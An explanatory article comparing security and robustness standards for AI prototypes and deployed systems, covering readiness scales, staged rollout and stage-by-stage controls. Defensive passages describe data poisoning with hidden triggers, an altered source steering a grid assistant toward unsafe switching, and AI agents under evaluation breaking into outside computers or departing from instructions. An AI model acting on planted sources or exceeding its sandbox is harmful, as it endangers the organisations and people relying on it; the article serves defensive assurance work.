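# Security and Robustness Standards for AI Prototypes and for Deployed AI Systems

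## Why are prototypes and deployed AI systems held to different standards?

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually apply looser rules to a system while they are testing whether it works than once people depend on it. A research team may run a half-finished program on borrowed data with few formal checks. Before a hospital or an army puts the same program into service, somebody normally has to show that it withstands attack, copes with unfamiliar conditions and will rarely make serious mistakes. The practice is older than AI, and versions of it exist for nuclear plants, aircraft and conventional software.

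A *prototype* is an AI system that a team builds to learn whether something works, and nobody outside the project depends on its output. A *deployed system* is in regular use, and its outputs or actions affect people or property outside the project. For example, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays is a prototype while its developers run it on archived images of past patients. It is a deployed system once it sets the order in which an emergency department's radiologist opens images every night. There is a good deal of middle ground. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) keeps an inventory of the federal government's AI, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has a separate "pilot" status, between pre-deployment and deployed, for systems in limited test use.

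Prototypes often run in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that limits what the software inside it can read, change or contact. The X-ray team might use a machine that holds copies of the images, has no internet connection and cannot write to patient records. (A regulatory sandbox is a different thing, a test scheme under a regulator's supervision.)

*Assurance* is the work of producing evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about a system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) urges AI developers to distinguish this from improving the system. Retraining the X-ray program so that it misses fewer cases is an improvement, but assurance requires reasons to believe a specific claim, such as that it will miss no more than one pneumonia in fifty. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe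 enough for a given use in a given setting. It has one main claim, such as that the program will not dangerously delay any patient's treatment. Narrower claims support the main one, for example that the program catches most cases and that a radiologist reads every image within four hours regardless. Each narrower claim rests on test results, duty rosters or other records. A *gate* is a decision point at which a system must meet stated criteria before it enters the next stage. For example, a hospital might refuse to connect the program to live images until it has passed a test on X-rays from two other hospitals.

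### Security and robustness

*Security* is the protection of a system, its data and its surroundings against deliberate attack or unauthorised action. A check that stops an outsider from swapping the X-ray program's model file is a security measure. *Robustness* is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those during development, for example when the hospital buys a new make of scanner. A system can have either quality without the other, though the two are easily confused because a weakness in either can cause a wrong output.

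Suppose the X-ray program is robust, working equally well at twenty hospitals, on old and new scanners, and for children and adults. Its developers retrain it every month on corrected diagnoses, which anyone with a staff login can upload. A malicious employee could submit several hundred images of diseased lungs with a small mark in one corner, all labelled healthy, and the next version might learn to label any image with that mark healthy. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, calls this data poisoning. Tests on ordinary images could still give excellent results, because none of those images carries the mark.

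An AI system can also cause harm without being attacked. Bloomfield and Rushby recount an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi then dragged the victim for several yards. No attacker was involved, so the accident doesn't show how well Cruise had defended its cars against hackers. Even perfect defences would have made no difference, because the car itself handled an unusual situation badly.

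### The argument for different standards

The argument for different standards starts with the amount of work that safety assurance takes. In the classical process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers identify what could go wrong, change the design to prevent it or reduce its effects, and then look for new hazards that the changes introduce (a fire suppression system can itself fail). They must then show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished software meets the specification, and that anything else in the software does no harm. If they discover a hazard late, they must repeat the process. For a prototype that changes every week, much of this evidence would describe a version that no longer exists.

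Security has the same problem to some extent. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with partner agencies in the US and elsewhere, concedes that building security in from the start takes significant resources, but maintains that it prevents costly redesigns later. Both can be true, and which matters more depends on how many prototypes are developed further.

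In medicine, few AI prototypes seem to reach deployment. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies and rated each on a nine-level readiness scale that NASA originally devised. They placed 74% at level 4 or below, which means no further than model development. Another 24% had tested a model in settings outside its development. Only 25 studies (2%) had connected a model to a working clinical environment, and in five of those the staff never saw its results. None had reached the top level, integration in clinical practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* found a similar pattern in a smaller sample, with all 46 studies stopping at or before validation on past records. Both reviews count publications rather than follow projects, so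 they cannot show what share of prototypes reach deployment. For example, a hospital that buys a working product may never publish a paper about it.

In business, by contrast, a survey of 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe found that organisations scrap, on average, 46% of AI projects between proof of concept and broad adoption (S&P Global, 2025).

A rough calculation shows how the gap between the two fields affects the case for postponing security work. Let *c* be the cost of full assurance at the start, *r* the higher cost of adding it to a finished system, and *p* the chance that the prototype survives. Waiting is cheaper on average when *p* × *r* is less than *c*, which means *r*/*c* is less than 1/*p*. If one prototype in fifty survives, which is the crudest reading of the intensive-care figures, late assurance can cost up to fifty times as much as early assurance before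 waiting becomes more expensive on average. If 54% survive, as in the business survey, the limit is a little under twice as much. A company with a good record of deploying its prototypes therefore has much less reason to postpone security work than a university department does.

That sum includes only the developer's money. The next premise is that a prototype's failures reach few other people. Bloomfield and Rushby follow the usual convention of defining risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. For example, an X-ray program that misses one pneumonia in fifty would make 20 mistakes on 1,000 archived pneumonia cases, and no patient would be worse off. In a hospital network that sees 50,000 such cases a year, it would make 1,000 mistakes, and some of those patients would wait too long for treatment. The error rate is the same in both settings, but the hospital network has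 greater *exposure*, the number of people, systems and hours that a failure could reach.

If assurance is expensive, much of it would be wasted on abandoned projects, and failures in research hurt hardly anyone, then the effort put into assurance should depend on how much harm a failure could cause. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly note that assurance is normally required only where harms must be rare. US federal policy applies a version of this rule. OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires agencies to carry out testing, impact assessments and other minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on how far the output determines decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency still applies the minimum practices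 where practicable.

Those conditions seem sensible because they make an agency keep exposure small rather than assume it is. The argument as a whole supports less assurance for prototypes, but still some. Early attention to risk may add little burden, since S&P Global found that organisations with fewer failed projects were more likely to weigh compliance and risk when choosing what to build. This is only a correlation, and better-run firms may do both.

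### The hidden premise

The argument that a prototype's failures reach few people because nobody uses it depends on the unstated assumption that a system in research cannot reach the outside world.

Current standards contain the same assumption. The ETSI standard covers AI from design to disposal, but its scope clause excludes academics who create and test systems "only for research purposes", which it describes as systems "which are not going to be deployed". The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the forerunner of the standard, has the same exclusion. One argument for the exclusion is that audit trails, incident plans and disclosure policies would be a heavy burden on a two-person university project, and many such projects use only public data and interact with no other systems. But the exclusion depends on what the researchers intend, which does not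 limit what their software can do. The code therefore excludes a doctoral student's experimental system with an open internet connection, but probably covers a firm that builds a modest tool for its own staff.

For the X-ray program the premise is nearly true, since a program that only returns a score can do little from a research machine. The premise is much weaker for an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and operating other software. An agent can send messages, alter files and log in to other computers if its environment allows it. In 2026, AI systems under evaluation at two laboratories broke into outside organisations' computers.

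The premise can also fail even if the AI does nothing unusual. The NCSC guidelines warn that a model file from a third party could allow an attacker to run code on the machine that loads it, and advise developers to isolate such files as they would any untrusted code. An attacker who gets in this way has whatever access the research machine has. The prototype may also be stored alongside real patient records, and a leak of those records harms the patients even if no doctor ever used the program.

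So the premise is a claim about the sandbox, and a team can check it. They can find out which networks the machine can contact, whose passwords it stores, and what data someone copied onto it in the first week and forgot about.

### What the word "stage" bundles together

The label "prototype" or "deployed" combines at least four separate variables. The first is exposure, which for software with network access includes everyone the software could affect as well as its users. The second is severity, or how bad a single failure could be. The third is reversibility, or whether anybody can undo the damage. Reversibility determines whether trial and error is a reasonable way to learn. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some "learning by doing" for new technologies, but not as a direct answer to risks that are irreversible or of high consequence to society.

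The remaining variable is the system's access to data, networks and actuators (motors, valves and other devices through which software moves physical objects). Developers control this variable more directly than the others. Under the UK government code, developers should grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and should keep development in dedicated, separate environments.

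In a typical project all four rise together, so "stage" works tolerably well as shorthand for them. But they don't have to rise together, as two hypothetical but ordinary systems show.

| | Film recommender, five years in service | Research agent for software maintenance, one month old |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Ten million subscribers | No users, but every system that its stored passwords open |
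| Severity | A dull evening | Stolen or destroyed data |
| Reversibility | The next list replaces a bad one | Backups may restore files; nobody can recall a leak |
| Reach | A row of titles on a screen | Files, networks and an administrator's account |

The agent poses more risk than the recommender, even though the recommender's store of viewing histories also needs protecting. A rule based only on maturity would still apply the stricter checks to the recommender and approve the agent with little scrutiny. Newness is itself a reason for more caution, because developers know less about how a system fails when it has little operating history. The agent would become the safer of the two as soon as its passwords and network connection were removed, though it would be no more mature.

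### The graded approach

Safety engineers have long used the term *graded approach* for matching effort to consequence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as making controls strict in proportion, as far as practicable, to the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control, and to the level of risk. The approach developed partly from quality assurance for nuclear power plants. IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) replaced earlier guidance that covered only those plants, and extended grading to radioactive waste, transport and smaller facilities. *Graded assurance* applies the same idea to evidence, setting its amount and rigour by the consequences of failure. These older schemes consider a project's stage, but never by itself. The US Department of Energy's definition, *Graded Approach*, lists life-cycle stage as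 one of seven factors, alongside the magnitude of any hazard and the particular characteristics of the facility.

Under the IAEA's graded approach, a requirement can be applied more or less strictly but not removed, whereas the research exclusions in the AI codes do remove requirements. Under the IAEA's rule, the developers of both the X-ray prototype and the research agent would have to control access to their machines, even though neither system has customers. A locked-down computer and a short list of users might be enough for the prototype, but the agent would need separate credentials, a restricted network and someone monitoring what it does.

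## Which stages lie between the laboratory and deployment?

An AI system usually passes through four stages: the laboratory, shadow mode, a supervised field test and deployment. The stages' names differ between fields, and some organisations split a stage in two or leave one out. At each step the developers let the system affect a little more of the world outside the project, and somebody has to approve the move.

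In the *laboratory*, the system runs in a sandbox on archived, public or artificial data. Only the project team sees the outputs, and the system may not act on anything outside the sandbox. The research lead typically signs off on the move to the next stage, together with whoever controls the live data the team wants to use there.

In *shadow mode*, called a silent trial in medicine, the system receives live inputs but its outputs don't influence any decisions. The X-ray program would score every new image as it arrived, while the radiologists kept working in their usual order. Only the team would see the scores, to compare them with the radiologists' diagnoses. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) recommends a period of shadow mode because nobody can anticipate every problem in real data, such as an outside supplier changing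 a file format without warning. It makes sense for the head of the department that will use the system to sign the next gate, since that department will have to deal with the system's mistakes.

In a *supervised field test*, the system's outputs affect real decisions for the first time. The test is limited in place, time or number of people, and a person or mechanism can override the system. A hospital might let the program rank the live images in one emergency department on weekday mornings, while a second radiologist checks the bottom of the list. The staff on duty see the outputs, so the test can show how people react to them, which shadow mode cannot. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that people using military automation have both trusted it blindly and rejected good advice from it, depending on how it was presented.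 Approval to go further normally comes from senior management and, in regulated fields, from a regulator too.

In *deployment*, the system works on live data for its ordinary users and may take any action its role allows, without the extra checks of the field test. Someone still has to decide periodically whether to keep it in use. Frontier AI laboratories often add a step before public release in which their own staff use the model for practical work.

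### Technology readiness levels

The readiness scale that Berkhout and colleagues used to rate intensive-care studies is much older than modern AI. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a seven-level version in 1974, and the agency adopted the present nine levels in the 1990s. At technology readiness level (TRL) 1, somebody has an idea for applying a result from basic research, such as a machine that combines hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity. At TRL 9, the technology works in ordinary operation as part of a larger system, as fuel cells did on the space shuttle. *Appendix VIII*, a summary from the US Government Accountability Office, puts laboratory demonstrations at around TRL 4.

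The levels mostly track where testing happens. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, follow a European version of the scale adapted for AI, in which levels 1 to 4 take place in the laboratory, 5 and 6 in relevant or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 in the real operating environment. They prefer to measure maturity by test environment rather than accuracy, because a high benchmark score does not make a technology ready for real use.

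Browne and Bailey point out that an AI prototype could reach TRL 7 by working in its operating environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A target-recognition system might do well in a field demonstration in clear weather and then fail in fog. Engineers call this difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use *distribution shift*. Unfamiliar conditions can impair a jet engine too, but Browne and Bailey argue that mechanical systems typically fail in more predictable and repeatable ways.

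### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

Lavin and colleagues, who included engineers from NASA and several technology companies, thought the full spacecraft process would be excessive for most AI projects, but the usual AI development process was too hasty. They proposed Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), which has ten levels with a review at the end of each.

| Level | What the team produces | The review |
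|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Ideas with a sound mathematical basis, and a research plan | The research lead alone |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Members of the research team |
| 2. Proof of principle | Results from simulated test conditions, and formal research requirements | Checks that the results are reproducible and support earlier claims |
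| 3. System development | Cleaner code with tests and documentation | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering join |
| 4. Proof of concept | A demonstration on real data from a possible use | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | A module of a larger application, with draft product requirements | Checks that all parties agree on the requirements |
| 6. Application development | Product-quality code, tested against changes in the data | Code quality, ethics and legal compliance |
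| 7. Integration | A connection to existing production systems, with tests of critical scenarios | Data pipelines, test suites and ethics |
| 8. Mission-ready | The final form, after shadow tests and gradual-release tests | Representatives of everyone with a stake decide whether to deploy |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring, maintenance and updates | Owners and others repeat the review at regular intervals |

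At Level 1, Lavin and colleagues accept "hacky" code and discourage full test coverage, because speed matters more while the idea may still fail. By Level 3, other engineers should be able to read the code and build on it, though everyone expects to rewrite it later. By Level 6, the code needs comprehensive tests and precise specifications.

The team also gives each requirement a risk score by multiplying the probability of failure by the component's value, rated from 1 to 10. For example, a component with a value of 8 and a 10% chance of failure scores 0.8, while one with a value of 2 and a 30% chance scores 0.6. The first deserves attention sooner, even though it is less likely to fail.

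The levels match the four stages only loosely. Levels 0 to 7 mostly cover laboratory work and shadow mode begins at Level 8, but no level is dedicated to supervised field tests. People outside the project may see the outputs even at a low level. In one of the paper's examples, a NASA project that looks for meteors in video of the night sky, the team opened a public website at Level 5 where visitors could check the model's findings. That was reasonable because misidentifying a meteor harms nobody, but a medical project at the same level would need much tighter limits.

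#### The record card

Each project has a record called a TRL Card, which the team extends at every level. The card lists the owner, the reviewers, the current level, and version numbers for the code, model and data. It also records things that developers know but seldom write down, such as their assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases that the system handles badly. The card links to an ethics checklist.

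The framework's public repository, *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, contains two completed cards. The Level 4 card is for an algorithm that searches for the best settings of an expensive process, and its developers recorded that they had not yet tested it extensively on noisy or sparse data. The Level 8 card describes the same algorithm inside software that tilts the panels of a solar farm. At this level, the software has to withstand faults and intrusions, run a live copy and a shadow copy, and switch to a fallback mode if something unforeseen goes wrong. The developers also noted that, in rare simulated cases, the software tries to tilt the two halves of the field by different amounts and then back again. Even at Level 8, if a new site has too little data to validate the algorithm, they can install the software in a "pass through" mode and collect data there before turning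 the new features on.

#### The handover, and the way back

Researchers hand the project over to product engineering at Level 5. A mixed group takes charge, and the original developers share what they know through demonstrations, example code or a software interface. By then, the developers must have completed every check they planned at Level 2. Lavin and colleagues want this level to be hard to pass, because passing it commits money and staff to a product. Managers often struggle to find either at this point, which is why it is nicknamed the "valley of death".

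A component can also officially drop to a lower level, which the framework calls a switchback, and must then pass the reviews again. Retraining the model on extra data does not by itself count as a switchback. A *discovery switchback* follows a technical surprise. For example, a vision algorithm might return from Level 6 to Level 3 because it turns out to work only with a type of camera that the finished product will not have. In a *review switchback*, the reviewers send a component back, often because priorities or budgets have changed. An *embedded switchback* is planned from the outset, such as a return from Level 4 to Level 2 for more research.

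The paper is inconsistent about the embedded switchback from deployment. In one passage, any changed component of a deployed system must return to Level 7 or earlier, but in another, the return is always from Level 9 to Level 4. Either return repeats the integration tests, but a return to Level 4 also repeats the demonstration on real data and the handover. An organisation that adopts the framework would have to decide which changes require a return to Level 4.

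#### One project through the levels

Lavin and colleagues describe a project that began as pure theory. At Levels 0 and 1, researchers studied how the geometry of a model's internal representation affects the way the model organises data. They found that a hyperbolic space, which curves so that it has far more room towards its edge than a flat space, arranged unlabelled data according to the data's natural hierarchy. Reviewers suggested applying this to images. At Level 2, the team generated artificial images to isolate particular features, and the method showed promise for picking out unusual images and examining how they differed from the rest.

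During Levels 3 to 5, the team settled on two uses, finding defects in metal surfaces and inspecting microscope slides of brain tissue. The reviews added requirements that users be able to interpret the results, see how confident the model was, and bring in their own expertise. Checks on data management also showed that pathologists might submit mainly the slides they found difficult, which would gradually skew the data used to train later versions. Outside experts helped design tests for this problem.

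The factory product then moved through Levels 6 to 9 without much trouble, although differences between sites disrupted the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the team added that balance to its automated tests. The team also used the return from Level 9 to Level 4 to bring experience from the field into its research, and later added video inspection. Work on the medical product split at Level 6, where product work continued while researchers improved the data processing and consulted clinicians. A pharmaceutical company then took over the product and built it into its own software.

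Lavin and colleagues credit the framework with catching problems early and easing the transfer to the pharmaceutical company. But they report no error rates, costs or timings for the project, and they don't compare it with a similar project that didn't use the framework. They were also describing their own method, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the levels and how much from a capable team.

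#### Uptake and revision since 2022

There is little public evidence that other organisations have adopted MLTRL. Outside teams are invited to contribute cards to the repository, but the owners and reviewers named on both examples all co-wrote the paper. In a copy saved in November 2025, the introduction still described the 2022 paper as "in-press", which suggests that nobody had maintained it closely. Companies could be using the framework privately. The general idea is used in industry. On its *AI Governance* page, the Norwegian energy company Equinor tells its developers to meet minimum governance requirements for each TRL, though the page does not mention MLTRL.

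Researchers have tended to propose new scales rather than revise this one. Vasquez and colleagues merged MLTRL with two other scales, partly because an outsider cannot apply MLTRL without a project's internal documents. Their scale has nine levels. An assessor finds the level that the test environment supports, then caps the rating if there is clear evidence of a weakness in any of six areas, including data quality and the legal right to use the data. The final rating is the lowest of these levels. Suppose a pilot had brought the X-ray program to level 7, but the hospital had never established its right to use the patients' images. If that gap capped the program at level 3, its final rating would be 3.

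This scale also has a weakness. Vasquez and colleagues place both shadow deployments and field trials at level 7, so a system whose outputs nobody uses can get the same rating as one that already changes the order in which patients are treated.

Other proposals put more weight on the people and institutions around the technology. Browne and Bailey would require a military system to meet a minimum standard in each of five areas: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence, governance, data and human readiness. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies in which commercial products at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1 on a similar scheme. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) similarly criticises TRLs for rating an artefact and leaving out conditions such as data-sharing agreements and human oversight. For example, the X-ray program might be technically ready, but a hospital with nobody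 to check its work would not be ready to use it.

### Canary releases and rollback

Software companies also limit exposure through *canary releases*, which they use for ordinary updates as well as for AI. Operators give the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, while everyone else stays on the old one. They then compare error rates, speed and complaints between the two groups. If the new version does well, they raise the share in steps until everyone has it. If it does badly, they carry out a *rollback*, returning users to the previous version.

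Lavin and colleagues list canary tests beside shadow tests at Level 8, but a canary release exposes real users to the outputs. In a supervised field test, somebody can catch an individual mistake before it does harm. A canary release has no such person by default, and its users may not know that they have a new version. Instead, it keeps the number of people harmed small, and its operators rely on statistics to detect the problem.

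Starting with a 1% release works well for a film recommender with ten million subscribers. It reaches 100,000 people, and if they stop clicking on the suggestions, the operators will notice within hours. It works badly for the X-ray program. A hospital network with 50,000 pneumonia cases a year sees about 960 a week, so a 1% release would cover about ten. If the old version misses one case in fifty and the new one misses one in twenty-five, the expected number of missed cases that week is 0.2 with the old version and 0.4 with the new one. These numbers are too small to tell the versions apart, and some of the correct diagnoses would arrive weeks later. The hospital would do better to run a field test first and then widen the release one department at a time.

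Rollback also has limits, because it restores software without reversing what the software has done, such as making a patient wait too long. With an AI agent, the new version's mistakes may also carry over to the old one, because an agent can save notes for later use. If the faulty version saved a false "fact" about which files were safe to delete, restoring the old model would leave that note in place. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback among an agent's basic runtime safeguards. To be of much use, rollback would have to cover the agent's memory and its changes to other systems as well as the model.

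### A ladder for physical systems

Physical mistakes are harder still to undo. As Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe, going back to an earlier software snapshot has no general physical equivalent. Materials spill or react, instruments drift out of calibration, and people may be standing nearby. For robots and automated laboratories they recommend four steps:

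1. Developers test the individual components on recorded or simulated data, including hostile and unfamiliar inputs.
2. They run the real hardware with inert materials and conservative limits, and measure the results independently.
3. Experts supervise a restricted set of procedures, with stop conditions fixed in advance and enough repetitions to reveal the ordinary failures.
4. The team introduces faults on purpose, such as sensors that disagree or poor calibration, and checks whether the system recovers.

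Under Zhu and Cai's approach, a robot that mixes chemicals would first work in simulation, then pour water instead of acid, then pour acid while a chemist watched, and finally cope with a scale that the team had deliberately set wrong. They would let it run unattended for longer, use more kinds of device or choose more of its own experiments only after these stages.

The ladder has no shadow mode, which suits such a robot poorly because the robot's actions affect what it sees next. The X-ray program's score for one image, by contrast, has no effect on the next image. If a human pours 10 millilitres where the shadow robot would have poured 20, every later reading reflects the human's choice, and the team never learns how the robot would have handled the results of pouring 20. Shadow mode can therefore test a robot's single decisions but not a long sequence of them. Testing with water solves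 much of this problem, since the robot really acts and a spill does little harm. Developers of software agents can do something similar by running an agent on a disposable copy of a system.

Zhu and Cai recommend the ladder but report no trial of it as a whole. They do have evidence that cheaper tests are not enough. In a 2025 study of AI agents that operated an atomic-force microscope, agents that could answer questions about the subject were not reliably competent in the laboratory, and the agents sometimes departed from their instructions. Simulations can also mislead, because an agent may learn shortcuts that work only in the simulator. Zhu and Cai therefore insist that the final evidence come from the environment where the system will work.

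### Retraining and ready-made models

A readiness level applies to a particular version of a technology, so the stages can start again after deployment, although all these schemes look like a line that ends there. In NASA's account of the fuel cell, if an engineer proposed a major improvement, the new design would start at TRL 1 while the original stayed at TRL 9. Hardware versions change slowly enough for this to cause little trouble, but a team that retrains the X-ray program every month produces twelve versions a year. If shadow mode and a field test took three months together, each version would be out of date before it reached patients.

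Lavin and colleagues' rule that changed components return at least to Level 7 is a partial answer. At that level, they recommend comparing each new model with its predecessors on a fixed "golden dataset", which software can do overnight. Teams could reasonably rely on automated tests for routine retraining and repeat the field test when the model's design or purpose changes. However, the golden dataset would not reveal the poisoned X-ray program unless the team had included marked images.

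A system can also lose its readiness without any change to its software. When the meteor project expanded to Australia and New Zealand, fireflies and other insects triggered false meteor detections. Vasquez and colleagues therefore reserve their top level for systems whose owners monitor them for such drift and have a process for retraining or feedback. A product without monitoring stays one level lower, even after launch. Qi and colleagues describe agents that update their memory and even their decision-making during use, which blurs the line between versions and leaves no obvious moment for a gate.

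*Foundation models* cause a different problem. These are large models, trained on broad data, that other developers adapt to many tasks, and one may have millions of users before a hospital considers using it. Lavin and colleagues say that the industry's default is to adjust a pretrained model on the company's own data and deploy it straight away, which skips Levels 5 to 7. They don't object to starting at a later level. One of their own projects, an app that recognises types of rubbish for recycling, began at Level 4 with an off-the-shelf vision model, but it went through every remaining level because components that work separately can fail when combined.

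The popularity of a foundation model is therefore weak evidence that a new product built on it is mature. Under MLTRL, a system has the level of its least mature part. Zhu and Cai go further and treat the unit of assessment as the combination of the model, the software around it, whoever delegates authority to it and the environment. A well-known chatbot newly used to sort X-rays is a new combination, so it belongs in the laboratory.

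The hospital also has less control over this product than over a program of its own. If the provider replaces the model with a newer one, the hospital's shadow-mode results will apply only to the old model, and nobody at the hospital will have signed a gate for the new one. Before testing, the hospital should find out whether the provider will let it keep a fixed version, and for how long.

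## Which security requirements tighten at each stage?

An AI system attracts different attackers as it moves from the laboratory towards regular use, because each stage adds something worth stealing or a new way to break in. Most security controls can therefore wait until the attack they prevent becomes possible. But some attacks begin in the laboratory and do their damage much later, so a few controls have to be in place from the start.

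### How the attacker changes

Nobody gains much by fooling the X-ray program in the laboratory, since no one acts on its scores. An intruder is more likely to want the archived images, the code or the trained model. For the most capable models, theft of the model is a serious danger in itself. An attacker may also want to plant something harmful in the prototype, which researchers build largely from other people's work, including public datasets, pretrained models and *dependencies* (packages of code that a program needs to run). The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products among the threats to new AI systems.

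In shadow mode, the research machine starts receiving images of current patients, with names and dates of birth attached unless someone removes them. It is also connected to the hospital's network, so an intruder who breaks into the machine might be able to reach the network from there. Tampering with a single image is still pointless, because the radiologists never see the program's score.

That changes in a supervised field test, when the outputs begin to matter. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to manipulate a system's inputs. One group of researchers printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid its wearer from person-detection software. Another group poisoned the training data of a program that reads road signs, so that a particular sticker on a stop sign made the program report a different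 sign. In the second attack, the data is poisoned in the laboratory, and the sticker triggers the error later on the street. As with the marked X-rays, tests on ordinary examples would not reveal it.

People near a system in the field can also tamper with it directly, for example by plugging something into a port, covering a camera or changing a settings file. Other attackers never go near the system but alter something it reads. *SoK*, a survey of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that helps run an electricity grid by consulting manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator accepts it.

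Deployment mainly gives attackers more opportunities. Someone who can query a model thousands of times may be able to build a copy of it or work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Smith and colleagues class both as stealing. DoD warns that attackers may flood a system with junk inputs to influence its outputs or to make monitoring it more expensive.

According to Thapa and colleagues, studies of AI security commonly assume offline tests, models whose workings are visible, and attackers with limited powers. Power stations and hospitals, however, have to run continuously, on old equipment, with components whose workings their operators cannot inspect. A prototype that withstands a published attack in the laboratory has therefore passed a fairly easy test.

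### The controls, stage by stage

A control should be in place from the first day if it protects something already valuable, such as patient data or a password, or if it can't be added later. A reasonable plan for the X-ray program might look like this, with each column adding to the ones before it.

| Control | From the first day | Added for shadow mode | Added for the field test | Added for deployment |
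|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Images without names, on an encrypted disk that only the team can open | A limit on which live records the program can read, and a deletion date for copies | The same limits for stored scores | Rules for deleting old data and retired models |
| Isolation | No connection to the internet or patient records | A one-way feed of images | Permission to reorder one department's list | A barrier between the program and unrelated hospital systems |
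| Credentials | A separate login for each person, and no passwords in the code | A read-only account for the program | An account that can change the list and nothing else | Regular reviews of who and what has access |
| Supply-chain records | Source, date and version of every dataset, model and package | A complete list of software components | A check of that list against known weaknesses | A new check with every update |
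| Adversarial testing | Quick tests by the team, including a search for poisoned images | An attempt to reach the hospital through the feed | An attack on the whole system by independent testers | New tests after major changes |
| Logging | Who changed the data, code or model | Which records the program read | Every score, and every override by staff | Automatic alerts, and someone to answer them |
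| Patching | Prompt updates to anything outsiders can reach | A regular schedule | A trial run of an emergency update | Deadlines that the supplier must meet |
| Incident response | One person to call, and a way to disconnect the machine | A contact in the hospital's privacy office | A rehearsed return to the usual reading order | A full plan for recovery and for informing patients |

Early *data protection* is the simplest requirement to justify, because the archived images are equally private throughout the project. The ETSI standard allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. A team should also reconsider how sensitive its data is as the project grows. DoD tells teams to consider the risks of combining information, since a collection can reveal more than its separate parts. It also recommends checking whether a system's outputs now call for a higher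 security category.

*Isolation*, by contrast, is strictest at the prototype stage. A prototype can work on a machine with no outside connections, but a deployed system has to connect to something to be useful. As isolation weakens, narrower permissions and closer supervision have to replace it. Thapa and colleagues use the term *bounded deployment* for a system whose authority, connections and possible damage its operators deliberately limit. Its actions go through controlled tools, a human approves the important ones, and operators can reverse changes. Complete isolation is inconvenient even in a laboratory, because researchers constantly download software packages. A common compromise is to let the research machine fetch packages only from a vetted internal store.

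*Credentials* cause trouble early because researchers tend to use their own. A prototype that runs under a doctor's login can open every record the doctor can, even if the program needs only a few. DoD would limit access to authorised people, devices and *service accounts* (accounts that belong to a program), and would limit what each may do. Creating a separate account at the start of a project takes minutes, much less time than later removing a personal password from dozens of scripts and every saved copy of them.

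*Supply-chain records* may be the clearest case of a control that a team cannot add later, because the details are easy to write down on the day of the download but often impossible to reconstruct two years later. The main record is a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a piece of software. If someone finds a flaw in a popular package, a team with this list can check in minutes whether it is affected. For public training data, ETSI requires developers to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, because people tend to discover poisoning after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection. Developers who pass model components to others must also publish a *cryptographic hash* of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file that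 changes if anyone alters the file.

*Adversarial testing*, in which testers act as attackers, can more reasonably be postponed, because a thorough test of a prototype that changes weekly would soon be out of date. ETSI requires security testing for systems that developers release to operators or users, and recommends independent testers. The test should cover the whole system. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker can change a setting, such as the threshold at which the system acts, without touching the model. If the X-ray program moves an image up the list whenever its score exceeds 0.5, raising that threshold to 0.99 would disable the program for most patients, but the model would still pass every accuracy test.

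Testers also need material from the early stages, because data and training choices are difficult to work out from a finished product. Smith and colleagues would therefore ideally begin the assessment before deployment, giving testers the training data and code and having them retrain the model independently. A laboratory that discards its early versions weakens this later test.

*Logging* in the laboratory can be little more than the change history that developers already keep. Once staff use the system, operators need to record what it and its users do so that they can investigate incidents. DoD lets officials accept the risk of not monitoring a system in certain cases, but they must document and justify the exception.

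*Patching* can conflict with research because scientists often freeze their software versions to repeat an experiment exactly. Freezing versions is tolerable on an isolated machine but dangerous on one that outsiders can reach. In later stages, a patch can also change how the model behaves. DoD therefore requires teams to fix serious weaknesses in the underlying machine and then retest the model. If they cannot fix a weakness before deployment, the official in charge must refuse approval or justify the deployment in writing.

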